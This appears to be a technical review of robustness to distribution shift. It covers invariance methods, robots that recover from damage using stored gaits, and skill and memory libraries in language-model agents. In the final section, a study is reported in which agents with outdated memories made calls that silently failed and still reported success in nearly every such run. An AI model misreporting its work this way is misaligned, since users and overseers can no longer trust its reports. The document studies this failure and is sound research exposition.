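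Foundation models are first trained on very broad data, and the kind of data seems to determine which line a model follows. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models trained on images alone and models trained on images with text followed separate lines. A vision-language model could therefore be less accurate on ImageNet and still do better on shifted images. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's error on one body of text predicts its error on other texts and tasks. The training data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. This favours choosing the data carefully over redesigning the network, although lower error on other texts is only indirect evidence of robustness to a major change.

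Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model's reasoning is grounded in its input, which matters for newer models. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight vision-language models on three benchmarks and scored how well each reasoning step was grounded in the images. Among models whose accuracy differed by no more than 1%, those with better-grounded steps lost 4–7% less under a shift. The paper calls the relationship a "behavioral law", which is too strong for eight models, most of them small by current standards. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that equally accurate models can rely on quite different cues.

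### Learning only relations that stay the same

Instead of making training broader, designers can use the differences between training environments to identify cues that are likely to fail. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed such a method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It splits a model into a representation Φ, which determines what information the model extracts from its input, and a final step w, which turns that information into an answer. The objective is

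minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is the best final step for Φ in every training environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means the model applies Φ, then w. The condition excludes any information that the model would need to use differently in different environments.

Suppose the parcel machine trains on equal numbers of parcels from two suppliers. Supplier A's stickers are right 95% of the time and supplier B's are right 85% of the time. The padding is right 80% of the time for both. The best weights, calculated as before, are:

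| Evidence | Best weight for supplier A | Best weight for supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 2.94 | 1.73 |
| Padding | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Ordinary training pools the parcels and relies on the stickers, which are right 90% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation can't use the stickers, because no single weight is best for both suppliers. It uses the padding instead, which gives 80% accuracy. If a third supplier's stickers are right only 10% of the time, the ordinary machine's accuracy falls to 10% and the invariant one's stays at 80%.

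The loss has to measure confidence as well as mistakes. If it counted only mistakes, following the sticker would be the best rule for both suppliers, and the condition would allow it.

The condition is hard to enforce exactly, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also gave a practical version, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + μ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

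In this version, Φ produces the score itself, w is a single number that multiplies the score, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope shows whether more or less confident answers would be better in environment e. If the machine gives the sticker its pooled weight of 2.20, its answers are not confident enough for supplier A's parcels and too confident for supplier B's, so the penalty is positive. If the machine uses only the padding, with a weight of 1.39, the penalty is zero.

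Two of the researchers behind this method, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then published the best-known evidence against methods of its type, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a shared test with seven datasets, each covering several environments. They compared nine algorithms and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results across all the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains claimed before DomainBed to inconsistent testing.

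Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. In the parcel example, a developer would usually choose μ by accuracy on further parcels from suppliers A and B. That would lead them to set μ to zero, which undoes the method, because following the stickers scores 90% and following the padding scores 80%. Tuning on parcels from the third supplier would avoid this, but would require data from after the change.

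*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed's rules don't address pretrained weights, which could give a model information about a supposedly unseen environment. The tie in DomainBed's averages might then partly reflect what every method gained from pretraining.

Averages can also hide the worst case. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) examined handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the answer. The clue was mostly right in two environments and mostly wrong in a third. Existing methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding a training environment in which colour was again mostly right left a large gap between the worst result and the typical one, but adding one in which colour was mostly wrong nearly closed that gap.

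The DomainBed result is good evidence that developers shouldn't expect an invariance method to beat well-tuned ordinary training on a typical image dataset. It is weaker evidence against the principle behind these methods, since ordinary training also fails when a cue reverses.

### What a fully robust agent must have learned

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that invariant relations would often be causal ones. For example, fragile contents cause packers to use thick padding, whatever stickers a supplier prints. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a related result, that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it predicts what would happen if something altered one of them.

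"Adapts well" means that the agent's regret is small. For every shift σ in the set,

(best possible expected reward under σ) − (the agent's expected reward under σ) ≤ δ

As δ falls to zero, the model that the agent must have learned approaches the true one.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to label unseen parcels, 80% of which are fragile. An experimenter tells it that a randomly chosen share q of the parcels has been replaced with sturdy ones. The best label changes from "fragile" to "sturdy" when q passes 37.5%, because at that point half the parcels are fragile: 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. An observer who sees the value of q at which the agent switches labels can calculate that 80% were originally fragile. Richens and Everitt apply the same reasoning to shifts in many variables and mixtures of those shifts, and recover the causal structure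 as well as the probabilities.

The theorem depends on demanding assumptions:

- The set of shifts includes every way of altering a single variable without regard to the others, and mixtures of such changes.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its reward. This suits a classifier better than a walking robot.
- Some of the shifts change which decision is best. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing.
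- The agent responds to the shift itself. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the same definition of an agent, as a map from shifts to policies. They give the example of a weather-reporting system that learns that a wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable system stops trusting the gauge and estimates the wind from other measurements.

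The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with the shifts and derives what it must know, so it doesn't show designers how to train one. Friedl and colleagues point out that training usually covers far fewer shifts than the theorem requires. A causal model that covers the remaining shifts needs other evidence, such as experiments, more varied data or prior knowledge. The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies, but not that the agent stores it as a separate part that engineers could find and inspect.

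The theorem makes some claims of general robustness less plausible. An agent that has learned only correlations may cope with many shifts, but not with all the shifts the theorem covers.

### Variation that training leaves out

Both forms of preparation depend on the variation in training. Tobin and colleagues' detectors worked with distractors present only if they had been trained with them. If supplier B's stickers had also been right 95% of the time, invariant risk minimisation would have kept using the stickers, because nothing in the data would have marked them as unreliable. In reinforcement learning, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the interaction shifted. None of the studies they selected tested a change in how observations arise or in how the agent's hardware and software carry out its policy.

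Defenders of large-scale training reply that designers needn't foresee each change, because a large and varied enough dataset will already contain most of what a system later encounters, including combinations that nobody thought to simulate. The separate lines for vision-language models and the influence of training data on language models support this reply, as does the robot hand's improvement with wider ranges. Developers can also train the largest models on far more varied data than the image classifiers of 2020 had. However, the tests may overstate how well these models cope with change. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for vision-language models use everyday photographs, short captions and generic questions like those in training. In use, the same models often have to handle medical images, charts or unusual lighting.

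A larger collection isn't always a better preparation. Taori and colleagues found models trained on 100 times as much data as usual that were no more robust for it. In Sanyal and colleagues' simplest experiment, more data with some wrong labels raised accuracy on familiar inputs and lowered it on shifted ones. Their theory suggests why. To memorise wrong labels, a model gives small weights to many irrelevant features. These do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can push many of them in the wrong direction together. In a simplified case with equal weights, an input that the model originally got right by a small margin goes wrong with a probability of at least about

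1 − e^(−ks²/2)

where k is the number of irrelevant features in use and s is the average harmful push on each, divided by the spread of the pushes. If s is 0.2, this minimum is 39% for 25 features and 86% for 100. When the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger collection contains more of them to memorise, and k grows. Cleaning the labels or stopping training earlier should help more here than collecting more of the same data.

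Scale also can't teach a system a relation that doesn't exist yet. If a lender adopts a new policy next year, no record from before then shows which applicants will count as good risks under it. Broad training may still help if it has taught the system to learn from recent experience, but the system then needs informative experience after the change. The robot hand could adapt to its broken joint because each movement provided evidence of what the joint could no longer do. When repayment takes years to observe, a credit model has no comparable evidence to learn from in the meantime.

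## The case for keeping a store of alternative strategies

Broad training and invariance methods are both meant to produce one policy that will survive the change. A designer who can't foresee the change can instead keep several different strategies, including some that aren't the best today, and let the system switch when the one in use fails. The parcel machine could have kept the padding rule as well as the sticker rule. If a worker opened ten of the new supplier's parcels, the sticker rule would be right for about one of them and the padding rule for about eight. Ten parcels are enough to show which of two existing rules works, even though they are very few to learn a new rule from.

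Keeping alternative strategies helps only if at least one still works after the change and the system can find it without too much delay or loss. The system also needs some feedback, which a lender would not have until repayments came in.

### Competing rules and remembered contexts

An early argument for keeping a store of alternative strategies came from dissatisfaction with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. In 1986, John Holland claimed that his learning classifier systems could perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* describes how classifier systems work.

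Each rule has a condition and an action, written with the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches anything. The condition 1#1 therefore matches the inputs 101 and 111. Each rule also has a fitness, which reflects how useful it has been in earning rewards. When several rules match the same input, they compete by bidding:

bid = β × specificity × fitness

Specificity is the share of the rule that isn't #, and β is a constant well below one. A rule's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. The winner transfers its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and any reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last action, so rules that act early in a sequence leading to a reward also gain fitness.

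Suppose the input is 101 and two rules match it. One has the condition 1## and a fitness of 60, the other has the condition 101 and a fitness of 40, and β is 0.1. Counting only the conditions, their bids are 2 and 4, so the more specific rule wins two times out of three. Then the environment changes, and the specific rule stops earning anything. It loses a tenth of its fitness each time it wins. After seven such wins its fitness is about 19 and its bid is below 2, so if the general rule's fitness has held steady, that rule now wins more often. The system has switched without any diagnosis of what changed. (Later schemes for weighting alternatives by their past results are more formal.)

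A genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining and altering fit ones, and the new rules tend to replace weak ones. It searches for a set of rules that work well together rather than a single best rule.

Holland's full design proved hard to get working. One early system learned to control a simulated gas pipeline with only 60 rules after about 1,000 simulated days, but this doesn't show that it could cope with a major change. In 1995, Stewart Wilson introduced a successor called XCS, which bases a rule's fitness on how accurately the rule predicts its reward instead of on the size of the reward. A rule that accurately predicts a small reward can therefore survive and be available if it becomes useful later. XCS also creates a new rule when no existing rule matches the input.

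Another reason to keep old strategies is that old conditions may return. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes a family of algorithms that learn from a stream of examples and keep only a window of those currently considered reliable. An early version discarded everything else, so it needed as many examples to learn a context on its thousandth appearance as on its first. A later version, FLORA3, saved descriptions of the concepts it had learned and reused them when an earlier context returned. A heuristic monitored the system's behaviour and controlled both the window and the reuse of old descriptions.

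FLORA3 suits recurring changes, but it stores only what it learned in past contexts, so it has no strategy for a change that has never happened before.

### Filling a store before anything goes wrong

MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Cully and colleagues used for their six-legged robot, fills a store with strategies that don't correspond to any past context. It works as follows:

1. Designers choose behaviour descriptors, which are numbers that describe how a solution behaves and not how well it performs. For the robot, these were the shares of time that each of its six legs spent on the ground.
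2. They divide the range of each descriptor into steps. Five steps for each of six legs gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, called cells.
3. The algorithm generates some random solutions, 400 in this case. It simulates each one and puts it in the cell that matches its behaviour.
4. It picks a stored solution at random, copies it and alters the copy slightly. Each gait had 36 settings, and each setting had a 5% chance of changing.
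5. It simulates the altered copy. If the matching cell is empty or contains a slower gait, the copy goes in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. It repeats the last two steps, 40 million times for this robot.

Each gait competes only with others that use the legs in much the same way, so a slow gait that barely uses the left middle leg can stay in the store. A search for the single fastest gait would discard it.

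Keeping these slower gaits also helped the algorithm find fast ones. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells, and its best gait reached 0.40 metres per second in simulation. Generating the same number of gaits at random filled about 8,600 cells, and the best gait reached 0.21 metres per second. A small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another type, so the algorithm can use the gait in one cell as a starting point for finding gaits for other cells.

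Building one store took 40 million simulated trials, which ran in about two weeks on a 16-core computer. At five seconds per gait, the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than six years.

### Searching the store after the change

Cully and colleagues call their whole method Intelligent Trial and Error. When performance falls by more than a set amount, the robot starts testing stored gaits. It begins with the speeds that the simulator predicted for an undamaged body, and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values along with their uncertainty, to correct them after every trial. The estimated speed of a gait x is

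μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

P(x) is the simulated speed of x. The list m contains the speeds measured in trials so far, and p contains the simulated speeds of the same gaits, so m − p shows how wrong the simulator was. The list k gives the similarity between x and each tested gait, and falls towards zero as their descriptors move apart. K gives the similarities among the tested gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise, so that two nearly identical trials don't count twice. After a single trial the formula is almost exactly

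new estimate = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x), where μ(x) is the gait's estimated speed, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that estimate, and κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a gait's favour. It stops when the best speed it has measured is at least 90% of the highest estimate in the store.

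In this invented example, a robot with a store of four gaits has lost a leg. It first tries gait A, which has the highest simulated speed, but reaches only 0.04 metres per second, 0.28 less than predicted. The table uses the similarity function and settings from the real experiment, with κ = 0.05.

| Gait | Simulated speed | Distance from A | Similarity to A | New estimate | Estimate plus κσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
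| A | 0.32 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | already tested |
| B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Gait D was the slowest of the four before the trial. A's failure greatly lowers the estimate for B, which uses the legs in nearly the same way, but barely changes the estimate for D, so the robot tries D next. If D reaches 0.22, no other gait has a higher estimate, and the search ends after two trials without the robot having to work out which leg is missing.

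Cully and colleagues ran 240 searches on the real robot, using eight separately built stores. The middle column gives the speed of the standard hand-designed gait, and the last column gives the median speed after the search.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
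| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With one of the four kinds of damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials, and most searches took between three and 16. Only two of the 240 searches reached the limit of 20 trials.

The team also took the method apart in simulation, removing each leg in turn, to find out which components mattered:

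| Method | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the store | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process and store, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Step-by-step improvement within the store | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process without a store | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Step-by-step improvement without a store | 0.02 | 0.06 |

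Most of the benefit comes from the store. Choosing gaits from it at random still gave about 80% of the full method's speed, because every gait in it was already the best of its type. The methods without a store had to search through all 36 settings and found no working gait in 17 trials. This is strong evidence that learning to walk again from nothing takes more than a few trials, but those methods date from 2015 or earlier. LocoFormer, which was trained very broadly, has since recovered within seconds without an explicit store.

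### Tasks that need many skills

All 13,000 of those gaits were ways of walking forwards. A robot in a maze also has to turn and sidestep, and it needs alternatives for each of those skills in case of damage. The store can then grow very quickly, which makes it slower to fill and search. With five steps per descriptor, each extra descriptor multiplies the number of cells by five, so going from six descriptors to ten raises the number from 15,625 to almost 10 million.

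In *Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery* (2022), Allard, Smith and colleagues built a robot's large movements from small ones. Their store has three layers. The bottom layer contains one-second movements of a single leg, and the middle layer combines six of these into one-second movements of the whole robot. The top layer chains three of those into a three-second walk to a particular spot. The middle layer also records which legs each movement relies on most, which gives up to 64 versions of the same movement. After damage, the robot can keep its planned route and learn by trial and error which versions still get it there.

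For comparison, the team built a single-layer store with a similar range of behaviour. Its roughly 72,500 gaits reached only about 2,530 different spots. The top layer of the hierarchical store reached about 2,980 with one entry for each, although the entry count leaves out the movements in the lower layers.

The robot then had to cross a simulated maze with seven kinds of leg damage. The table gives the number of actions it took. Three-quarters of runs finished within the 75th percentile figure, so it reflects the harder runs. The figures are medians across repeated tests.

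| Store | Median run | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 24 | 32 |
| Single layer, one gait per spot | 28 | 40 |
| Single layer, many gaits per spot | 32 | 39 |
| 21 stores, each for a particular kind of damage | 39 | 48 |
| Hierarchical, with the damage known in advance | 19 | 24 |

The paper's headline result is 20% fewer actions in the most challenging scenarios and 57% fewer complete failures. The 20% compares 32 actions with 40 at the 75th percentile, so "most challenging" refers to harder runs, not harder mazes. Compared with the store that needed 39 actions, the reduction is 18%. A complete failure meant taking more than 80 actions, often because the robot had flipped over or got stuck in a corner. The 57% also applies only to the store that had one gait per spot. The other two methods used for comparison had fewer failures but were slower.

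The failure figure is also uncertain because an extended version of the study, *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2022), reports the same numbers of actions in simulation but a 78% reduction in failures.

The extended study also tested a real robot after removing its right middle leg, with 16 runs per method. The robot needed a median of 26 actions with the hierarchical store, compared with 46 with the large single-layer store and 53 with the small one. Runs with the large store took on average more than five times as long as those with the hierarchical store, because the planner had many more gaits to consider.

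These results support using a hierarchy to manage the growth of the store, at least for walking. However, designers must do more work, because they have to define useful behaviours at every layer. If the bottom layer lacks a leg movement that the damaged robot needs, the layers above can't supply it. Skill libraries for agents built on language models raise similar questions of size and organisation.

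The stores built for particular kinds of damage did worst, but this is weak evidence for favouring general variety over contingency plans, because the team had reimplemented that method with 21 stores instead of the original 57 and had changed its planner. The last row of the table shows that knowing the damage affected performance more than the choice between the hierarchical store and its best rival.

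### The cost and danger of trials

Searching the store means running experiments on a system that has just failed. Some of Cully and colleagues' damaged robots flipped over while testing gaits. The software scored each flip as zero and continued, which is reasonable only where a fall does little harm. Searching without a store often made their robotic arm hit itself, so the team checked those movements in simulation first. Movements from the store were much less likely to do this, because the store excluded any that caused a collision on the undamaged arm. This gives some protection, but damage may make a previously safe movement unsafe.

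Another problem, which simulated tests rarely include, is that each trial changes the robot's starting state for the next. Kim designed the October 2026 study of irreversible leg damage around this problem. The simulated robot had 24 gaits and at most ten trials. Each trial lasted 0.75 seconds, or 1.5 if it went well, and the robot then walked for another 0.75 seconds with the best gait so far. Nobody reset the robot between trials, so a stumble in one carried over into the next.

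Kim's method chose gaits by how well it predicted they would work over a longer walk, using data from 1,944 earlier simulated runs. It also penalised gaits with uncertain predictions, because an unfamiliar gait may cause a fall, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error gives such gaits a bonus because testing them provides information. When Kim removed the penalty in 27 preliminary tasks, the quality of the final gait fell by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1.

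The main test had 108 tasks, split equally among a missing leg, a leg broken partway down and a leg with locked joints. Compared with a method modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, Kim's method improved the final gait by 0.106 and the average over the whole recovery by 0.044. The share of tasks that ended with a very poor gait was 27.8 percentage points lower than with the Intelligent Trial and Error-style method and 17.6 points lower than with no adaptation.

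Caution probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Kim's method received a description of the damage, and its earlier runs covered the same three kinds of damage on other legs, whereas the rival method had neither. The search stopped after one trial in 50 of the 72 tasks with a missing or broken leg. Kim suggests that a good first choice may explain much of the benefit there, though the resulting gaits were still poor.

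A search may not be worthwhile when the present strategy still works fairly well, because the system has more to lose by trying others. With locked joints, the robot's usual gait averaged 0.418 over the recovery period, compared with about 0.1 for the other two kinds of damage. The search improved the final gait by 0.098 but lowered the average over the recovery period by 0.035, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kim also mentions methods that allow only trials that a model predicts will be safe. Their guarantees depend on the model's assumptions, and Kim's own method offers no such guarantees.

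In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019) object to the computation needed to build a store and the several trials needed to search it on a damaged robot. They instead train a single policy on many kinds of damage. A network compares the robot's sensor readings with those of a healthy simulated robot, identifies the damage after one trial and passes the diagnosis to the policy.

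The work of building a store is the weaker objection, since designers do it only once for each type of robot, before use. The objection to repeated trials is more serious, and the results with known damage in the maze suggest that a correct diagnosis is valuable. But this kind of diagnosis can identify only the damage on its list. Verma and colleagues allow for up to two damaged legs out of six, with one of two kinds of damage on each, which gives 73 possibilities, including no damage. A bent leg or a loose motor might match none of them, whereas searching the store requires only measuring the robot's speed.

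### When nothing in the store works

The most basic objection to keeping a store of strategies is that a change may disable all of them, even if the store is large. Suppose a store holds 13,000 gaits, each with a 1% chance of still working after some kind of damage. If the gaits work or fail independently, at least one will almost certainly work. But if they belong to ten independent families, and all the gaits in a family work or fail together, the chance that at least one gait works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

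Variety therefore matters more than size, and the behaviour descriptors determine what kind of variety the store has. The choice of descriptors made little difference for the walking robot. Cully and colleagues tried ten other sets in simulation, including the energy used by each leg and the tilt of the body, and the median speed after 17 trials was never more than 17% below the original result. Descriptors drawn at random from the combined list came within about 4% of that result. But engineers had written that list, and most of its entries measured each leg separately, which captures the kind of difference that matters when a leg fails.

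In experiments with a robotic arm, the choice of descriptor limited how well the arm could adapt to damage. The arm had eight joints and had to drop a ball into a bin. The store's only descriptor was the final position of the gripper, so for each position it kept just one posture, the one with the most evenly bent joints. This meant the same store worked wherever the bin was. Researchers damaged the joints in 14 different ways, and for 12 of them the arm reached the bin in every run. For the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the postures that would have worked were too different from any in the store.

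More descriptors would have preserved more postures but enlarged the store. The arm's grid had 20,000 cells, and one extra descriptor with five steps would have increased that to 100,000. Designers who want better coverage have to accept this growth unless they can find a hierarchy that suits the task.

Chance also affects coverage. Allard and colleagues built four copies of the small single-layer store by the same procedure and tested each on the real robot with its leg missing. One copy contained many gaits that didn't rely on that leg, and with it the robot needed a median of 28 actions. With each of the other three, it needed more than 50. This resembles the image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and nobody could have identified the best store from its performance on an intact robot. Building and keeping several stores would give some protection against poor coverage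 in any one of them.

MAP-Elites can only store behaviour that the controller can produce, so better descriptors cannot fix every gap in coverage. Cully and colleagues built their stores on flat ground, and the damaged robot still found fast gaits on simulated slopes of up to 10 degrees. It did worse on steeper slopes, probably because its simple controller couldn't keep the legs vertical.

A system that keeps a store of strategies can also create new ones. Holland's systems kept generating new rules, and a robot could begin learning a new gait once the search of its store had failed. But it would first have to recognise the failure, and the stopping rule in Intelligent Trial and Error doesn't test for that. The rule compares the best measured speed with the highest remaining estimate, and both can be very low. If every estimate had fallen below 0.03 metres per second, a gait that reached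 0.03 would end the search. Designers therefore need to set a separate minimum speed, below which the robot stops, asks for help or starts to learn something new.

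## Stored skills and memories in language-model agents

The designers of the six-legged robot filled its store in simulation, before anything went wrong. A language-model agent usually builds its store while it works. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next action, such as clicking on a web page or sending a request to a calendar service. The model's weights normally stay fixed between tasks, so an agent without a store starts each task with no record of the last one. An agent with a store saves programs or written lessons from its own work and puts the relevant ones into the model's input in later tasks. The model then adapts through in-context learning.

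### How an agent fills its store

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early agent of this kind, which plays the game Minecraft through programs that GPT-4 writes. It works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's present situation and abilities, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. The agent looks up the five saved programs whose descriptions best match a rough plan for the task.
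3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the saved ones.
4. The game runs the program, and GPT-4 revises it in response to error messages or reports of missing materials.
5. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.
6. If the check succeeds, the agent saves the program together with an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so the agent can find similar descriptions by comparing lists.

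The experimenters then put the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With its library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly saved time. The new world had the same rules as the old one, so a saved program for making a pickaxe still worked.

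More recent agents often save written lessons instead of programs. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent saves strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, these lessons raised the success rate of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the shopping tasks alone, the agent scored 39.0% without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

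The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Its errors seem to have done little harm, because simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. But the websites' rules stayed the same, so good lessons did not later become bad. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept store management simple, and their agent only adds lessons.

A store that only grows eventually becomes too long, and having a model condense it is risky. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent whose model rewrote all its notes after every step. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes. Their system keeps the notes as separate short items, counts how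 often each has proved helpful or harmful, edits items one at a time, and removes near-duplicates.

### Revising a library or only adding to it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, tested what happens to a skill library when an agent's work changes. In their system, SpeedRunner, a coding agent revises the library after every ten tasks. It writes programs to search the task records for repeated patterns and failures, then adds, edits or deletes functions. It can also hide helper functions from the acting model, so that the model has fewer options to consider.

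The team compared SpeedRunner with three other methods, all using the model GPT-5.4-mini:

- ReAct, the plain agent, learns nothing between tasks.
- Online prompt optimisation (OPO) keeps its lessons as prose and updates the agent's instructions after each batch of tasks.
- Agent Skill Induction (ASI) turns successful attempts into functions and only ever adds to its library.

The agents worked in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science with 25 basic actions, such as connecting two objects or opening a container. They trained on electricity tasks for 200 rollouts (complete attempts at a task), then moved to classification tasks without changing whatever they had stored. The experiment used three random seeds.

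When the tasks switched from electrical work to classification, the success rate and cost of every method moved back towards those of the plain agent. The two kinds of task have few steps in common, so the functions for electrical work were of little use, and the agents had to learn again. SpeedRunner did best on both kinds of task. By the end it had about 40 functions, while ASI had about 160 and its success rate had levelled off below SpeedRunner's.

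The team then retested the agents on electricity to see what they had retained. The table compares these results with each method's results before it learned classification.

| Method | Change in success on electricity | Change in cost on electricity |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner, which revises its library | −3.3 percentage points | −27.1% |
| ASI, which only adds functions | +4.4 percentage points | +40.6% |
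| OPO, which keeps prose instructions | −5.6 percentage points | +6.8% |

Revising the library seems to have slightly reduced retention, while the library that kept everything preserved the old skills. However, each test had 30 tasks and was run with three seeds, so SpeedRunner's loss amounts to three attempts out of 90 and ASI's gain to four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The changes in cost are much larger, and they fit the way the libraries grew, since a model with a larger library has to read and choose from a longer list of functions. In Crafter, a survival game, ASI's library outgrew the model's input limit, after which the method could no longer update it.

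Part of the difference may come from how well the model organises what it learns. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which tests several kinds of work, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly compact library of skills and reused them often, while the older GPT-4o built a larger library and used it less.

The comparison between SpeedRunner and ASI also doesn't isolate the effect of deletion, because SpeedRunner analyses its records with code and hides its helper functions, and ASI does neither. The experiment allowed no second attempts, so the team had also removed the step in which ASI checks a new function by repeating the task. Restoring that step in a separate test on electricity raised ASI's average success but did not lower its cost, and SpeedRunner still did better on both.

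Saving skills as programs has its own drawback. With a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, SpeedRunner used fewer tokens than OPO but had a lower final success rate in all three environments tested. In Crafter, it cut calls to the model by 94%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the programs had become too rigid for a game with random events and left too few decisions to a capable model.

The switch from electricity to classification changed the agents' tasks but not how their environment worked. A function that connected a battery to a wire would still have worked after the switch. The experiment therefore shows the harm of keeping skills that have become irrelevant, which is a milder problem than keeping skills that no longer work.

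### When stored experience becomes wrong

Companies often change the tools that agents use. They may rename a field, replace a list of allowed values or reverse the meaning of a number. In the task manager Todoist, the highest priority is 1 in some of the interfaces that agents can use and 4 in others. An agent that has learned one convention and then meets the other faces concept shift, because the same request now needs a different call. An error would at least alert the agent to the problem, but many services accept the old call and ignore or misinterpret part of it.

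In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such silent changes. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Agents in two groups completed a task on one version and then received a similar task. One group stayed on the same version, so its experience was valid, and the other switched versions, so its experience was out of date. A third group had no earlier task. The team tested six models and ran every change in both directions.

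| Agent's experience | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Valid | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

The incomplete documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, so agents without experience had to guess. The ranges in the last column cover different kinds of change.

In one case, the calendar field "attendees" had been renamed "guests". The tool definition in the model's input included the new name, but the agent still used "attendees". The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent then reported that it had scheduled the meeting. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a report of success.

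Experience caused harm mainly by making the agents less likely to check the documentation. Agents without experience searched it in every run when it was the only place to find the field names, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Skipping the search accounts for much of the efficiency that experience provides, but nothing in the agents' reasoning distinguished the cases where skipping was safe from those where it wasn't.

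More experience made this worse. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

In these tests, the earlier task was still in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested longer-lasting forms of memory: a file of notes, notes that the agent retrieves by similarity, and a saved script. They made the final task depend on information from the earlier one, such as who belonged to a review panel, so that the agents needed their memory. With these forms of memory, outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid experience. The drop was 53 points when the earlier task was in the conversation. The agents usually remembered the right people but failed because they had also written the old field names or values into their notes.

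A notice that the service had been updated, with a version number, raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when it was placed next to the request and the documentation was complete. When the documentation was incomplete, success with the same instruction was 25%, because the documentation lacked the answer.

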